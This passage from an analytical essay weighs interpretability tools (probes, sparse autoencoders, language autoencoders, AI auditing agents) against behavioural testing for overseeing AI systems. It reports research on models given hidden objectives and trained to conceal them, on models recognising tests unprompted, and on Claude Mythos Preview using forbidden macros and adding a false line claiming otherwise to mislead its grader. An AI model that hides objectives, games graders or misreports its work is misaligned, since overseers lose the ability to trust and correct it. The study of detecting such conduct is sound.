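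Gaube and colleagues, following Sterz and colleagues, hold that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the control to take it. They judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure alone, the refund supervisor who blocks everything would count as fully effective, though she understands nothing about the AI. Their most demanding form of oversight, which they call synergy, excludes her because it requires the overseer to leave good outputs alone, and so to be able to tell them from bad ones.

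Manheim and Homewood argue that overseers generally need to understand more than a system's behaviour. They list its inputs and outputs, its design and components, the interactions between its parts, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They add that tools for explaining and interpreting AI are often critical. For the refund agent, the company already knows or can ask for much of this, such as which payment tools the agent can use, which version of the model it runs on, and whether the filter checks messages before or after the agent sends them. None of that comes from studying the computations inside the network. Their example of a device that helps an overseer is a car's speedometer, which shows the driver how fast the car is going but not how the engine works.

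Faas and colleagues watched people oversee an AI with hardly any model of its behaviour. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants felt better about using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to decide where to look, and they asked for more insight into its capabilities and decision process. The study recorded participants' experiences and preferences, but did not measure whether this approach helped them catch more errors.

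A model of an AI's behaviour might help a checker find more of its errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI marks 82 answers and gets 8 wrong, and the checker has time to examine 20 properly. If she picks them at random, she will find about 2 of the errors on average. Now suppose she knows, without knowing why, that the AI is unreliable on answers that paraphrase the textbook. If there are 20 such answers and they contain 6 of the errors, she can check those and find all 6.

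An overseer's knowledge makes her effective only if she can use it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the drone's crash. The paper recommends that designers help overseers understand the situation and the AI's strengths and limitations, and make sure that overseers can prevent bad outcomes.

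Behavioural knowledge can therefore satisfy Article 14 and the condition of epistemic access, as long as it is accurate about the situations the overseer will face. Neither specifies how accurate it must be. An overseer who had received OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.4 would have known about the limitation but underestimated its frequency by a factor of 21.

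## What knowledge of the AI's internals adds

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 itself when it made that forecast. A developer who holds an AI's weights has the most faithful model of it possible, an exact copy that performs the same computations and gives each reply with the same probability. OpenAI still badly misjudged how often calculator hacking would occur, mostly because its simulation of the AI's surroundings differed from the live system.

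### The developer's exact copy

An exact copy of an AI lets its owner see what the AI does with a particular input, but it doesn't show which inputs to try or explain the results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. Anthropic could get more Russian answers by running the model again, but that wouldn't explain them. The likely cause was training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. From that short explanation, Anthropic knew what to repair.

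An exact copy of an AI is a perfect model of it, but an overseer can have one without understanding the AI. Interpretability researchers look for a much smaller model that keeps little more than what the overseer needs to know.

Even the AI itself may have no special insight into its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict its own behaviour and, in a separate run, the other model's. The other model always did about as well as the model predicting itself.

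For simple enough systems, an auditor who can query the model gains almost nothing from also seeing its weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of age. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times by inventing patients and checking their predicted outcomes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

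GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model. Liu and Yang had it do this again for two neural networks without planted flaws, this time with access to the weights. The formulas' R², where 1 means a perfect match with the network's predictions, was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, AI auditors also did as well without the weights as with them on simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights.

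The audits had weaknesses that access to the weights might not have fixed. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written for those flaws found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported over a thousand other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because the problems were real but small.

The stroke models take only 25 inputs, so an auditor can vary them systematically. The refund agent accepts anything a customer might write. Nobody can explore all of that by asking it questions, so examining its internals could be a shortcut.

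### Training a probe

The simplest way to read an AI's internals is to train a probe, a small detector for one property. Suppose the refund company wants to know when its agent is following an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. It would need white-box access and could proceed like this:

1. Collect past or staged cases in which the agent followed a hidden instruction, and cases in which it followed the customer's own request.
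2. Run the agent on all of them and record its activations at one stage of the computation. For each piece of text, these are a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, h₁ to h_d.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the first group of cases and low for the second:

$$\text{score}=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d+b$$

4. Choose a threshold for the alarm, using fresh cases. A lower threshold catches more hidden instructions but raises more false alarms.

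The company can then compute the score for each new action before the payment goes out. This takes very little extra computation, because the agent computes the activations anyway.

A probe shows that the activations differ between the two groups, but this doesn't prove that the agent uses the difference or explain its behaviour. The probe can also learn an irrelevant difference. If every staged email with a hidden instruction was unusually long, the probe might only detect long emails. The company therefore has to test the probe on cases it made in a different way.

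### What a detector is worth

Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's routine-looking actions are harmful, and that the probe raises an alarm for 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 actions, the company can expect these numbers:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,975 | 94,525 |

A completed action is still worth 1, damage −100 and a blocked action 0. Letting every action through gives a total of 99,500 − 50,000 = 49,500, or 0.495 per action. Blocking the actions that set off an alarm gives a total of 94,525 − 10,000 = 84,525, or 0.845 per action.

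Only 400 of the 5,375 alarms are real, so the chance of harm given an alarm is 7.4%. That is well above the supervisor's threshold of just under 1%, so she should still block the action. Without an alarm, the chance of harm is about 0.1%, and she should let the action through.

To work this out, she needs the probe's error rates, the frequency of harm and the values of the outcomes, but she doesn't need to know what any of the weights mean or how the agent makes its decisions. A filter that used only the agent's messages would be worth as much to her if it had the same error rates.

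The 80% catch rate is the hardest of these figures to measure, because real harmful actions are rare and staged ones may not resemble them. But even if that estimate is far off, blocking after an alarm is worthwhile, given the other figures, as long as the probe catches more than about 10% of harmful actions.

The probe's usefulness depends much more on how common harm is. If only 0.05% of actions were harmful, the chance of harm after an alarm would be 0.79%, below the threshold, so the supervisor should ignore every alarm. Cutting the probe's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make it useful again, because the chance of harm after an alarm would rise to 3.8%.

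### Features and circuits

A probe can only look for something the overseer has already thought of and has examples of. Researchers use feature analysis to find out what a network represents without deciding in advance what to look for.

Single activations rarely have a clear meaning because a network represents more concepts than it has activations. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. They call these patterns features and label each one by examining the texts in which it is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

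A circuit is a group of features that affect one another. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can check whether a feature matters by strengthening or weakening it and seeing whether the answer changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use natural language autoencoders to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the AI learns to turn activations into text, and another learns to rebuild the activations from that text. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

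Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, which looks like a lie about where the number came from.

The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem. The researchers then traced how features contributed to the answer and found that a feature for "ends in 91", computed before the tool ran, had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone.

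This does explain a behaviour, but the method's descriptions often contain false claims about the text the AI is reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur across several words more than single details, and recommend checking important findings with another method.

Sparse autoencoders have done worse in direct comparisons. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. Simple probes did better, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data, but that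 simpler methods achieved similar results.

A comment on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about that work, argues that such results matter little to anyone who only wants to discover unknown features. This is fair, since a probe can't discover anything that nobody has labelled. But sparse autoencoders can also fail at discovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. If a dictionary is that incomplete, an overseer learns very little from finding no "deception" feature in it.

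### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game to see whether investigators could find something they didn't know to look for. One group of researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers during training. The researchers trained the AI on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The AI put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher, and the auditors had to find this motive.

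*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei adds that some teams used interpretability tools productively. Four teams are too few to show how much the tools contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise.

Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning.

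Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the AI, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. Using the autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data.

The descriptions in ordinary language passed a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool without the Oxford documents, though they started from a copy of the altered AI. Agents with this tool and a chat window could identify the motive without any training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't help. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read a description of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

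The tool helped agents connect odd habits to a single cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. It also didn't help agents who could search the first-stage training documents, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately. The researchers had changed the scoring rules to give more credit to evidence from the AI's internals, because the old rules undervalued it, but this change makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

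### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

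| Tools added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best cases, a second AI wrote a variety of prompts for the agent. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts. A company that rents its AI might not be able to use these techniques, since they require more than sending messages and reading replies.

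Access to a tool that uses a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

Some successes don't show in the averages. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder that pointed it towards AI policy. But two of the techniques that needed no access to the model's internals found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

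Noisy tools also misled the agents. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed the models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false confessions. More information can make an overseer do worse if she can't tell which parts matter. Conant and Ashby's regulator never has this problem, because it always responds optimally to the information it receives.

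Results on planted behaviours also depend on how the researchers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four interpretability methods detected the quirk much more easily after some training methods than after others. The most realistic training method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. High scores on such benchmarks may therefore reflect the training method more than the quality of the interpretability tools.

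### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues looked for model behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent read models' replies to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and flagged anything unexpected. It then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B made a mistake in 26 of 30 attempts to say which numbers a short piece of code could produce. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs $1 to $2 and needs no access to the model's internals.

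The researchers then used these cases to test three interpretability tools that had worked on planted behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools.

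Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier because they leave something out of place in the activations. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, the word may show up in the activations during an unrelated conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the overseer can see it too, but she doesn't know the link between that cause and the behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, that link appeared in the ordinary-language descriptions in only 0.6% of cases.

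They also re-examined the four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, including the Russian answers and the rigged tool. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The original findings could still be correct, but it is unclear whether the interpretability tool contributed anything that a good guesser couldn't.

Karvonen and colleagues could only test the tools on behaviours whose causes they could confirm by editing prompts, which anyone who can run the AI can do without interpretability. The tools would be most valuable where such experiments are impossible. Their failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones, but does not prove that they fail there. The test also allowed the tools to read activations but not change them.

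### Evidence that behaviour may not give

One of these harder questions is whether an AI has recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the tool's 50 descriptions referred to a test. They found signs in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

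When the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed about as common, which suggests that the signs track recognition. But the tool missed some cases. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the tool detected recognition less often than the model wrote about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as probabilities, so testers can't use them to work out how many of their clean tests still count. But they can use them to compare two versions of a test and choose the one the AI recognises less often.

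Motive is also hard to infer from behaviour. In training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead whatever was grading the script. A program that searches for macros would have caught the violation without any information about the activations.

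But the motive could affect what an overseer does next. She would correct the script either way, but an AI that tries to fool its grader may need retraining or closer supervision. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Nobody can check such a finding against the truth, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards usually hedge about how far to trust interpretability tools.

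### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Amodei's essay in May 2025 with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He still thought it worth funding, but no longer expected it or any other current method to be reliable against a superintelligence.

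Nanda accepts that a deceptive AI could tell testers whatever they want to hear, and that faking its internal computations seems much harder. But he thinks people who make this argument for interpretability hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Its tools make errors, and networks pack concepts together in ways that are hard to separate. It is especially hard to show that something is absent, so an overseer who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or she missed it.

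One reply suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden in it. Another commenter answered that, as far as he knew, existing explanations covered at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they tried to explain. Nanda doubted that running even the 99.9% would be safe if it consisted of very many small rules, because nobody could be sure what the rules would do together.

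He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several, since its mistakes might differ from those of behavioural methods. Suppose the refund company supplements its probe with a second detector that reads the agent's written reasoning and has the same error rates. If the two make mistakes independently, they both miss only 4% of harmful actions. Blocking whenever either raises an alarm then yields 0.878 per action instead of 0.845, even though it blocks more harmless actions. If the second detector raises alarms in exactly the same cases as the probe, it adds nothing.

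By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and had decided to test its methods on concrete tasks instead, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". Anthropic, by contrast, aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The published comparisons from 2026 don't show interpretability close to that goal.

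These comparisons might underrate interpretability, however. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that companies work much harder to make their products sound trustworthy than researchers do with their test models. The outputs of real products might therefore be less revealing than those of test models, which would make their internals more useful by comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues' results partially test this, because some of their models were trained more strongly not to confess. On those models, the tools that used internals did worse on average than ordinary chat. Having the models continue plain text still succeeded in 82.6% of attempts when they had learned their behaviour from documents. When they had learned it from example conversations, no tool, whether or not it used internals, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.
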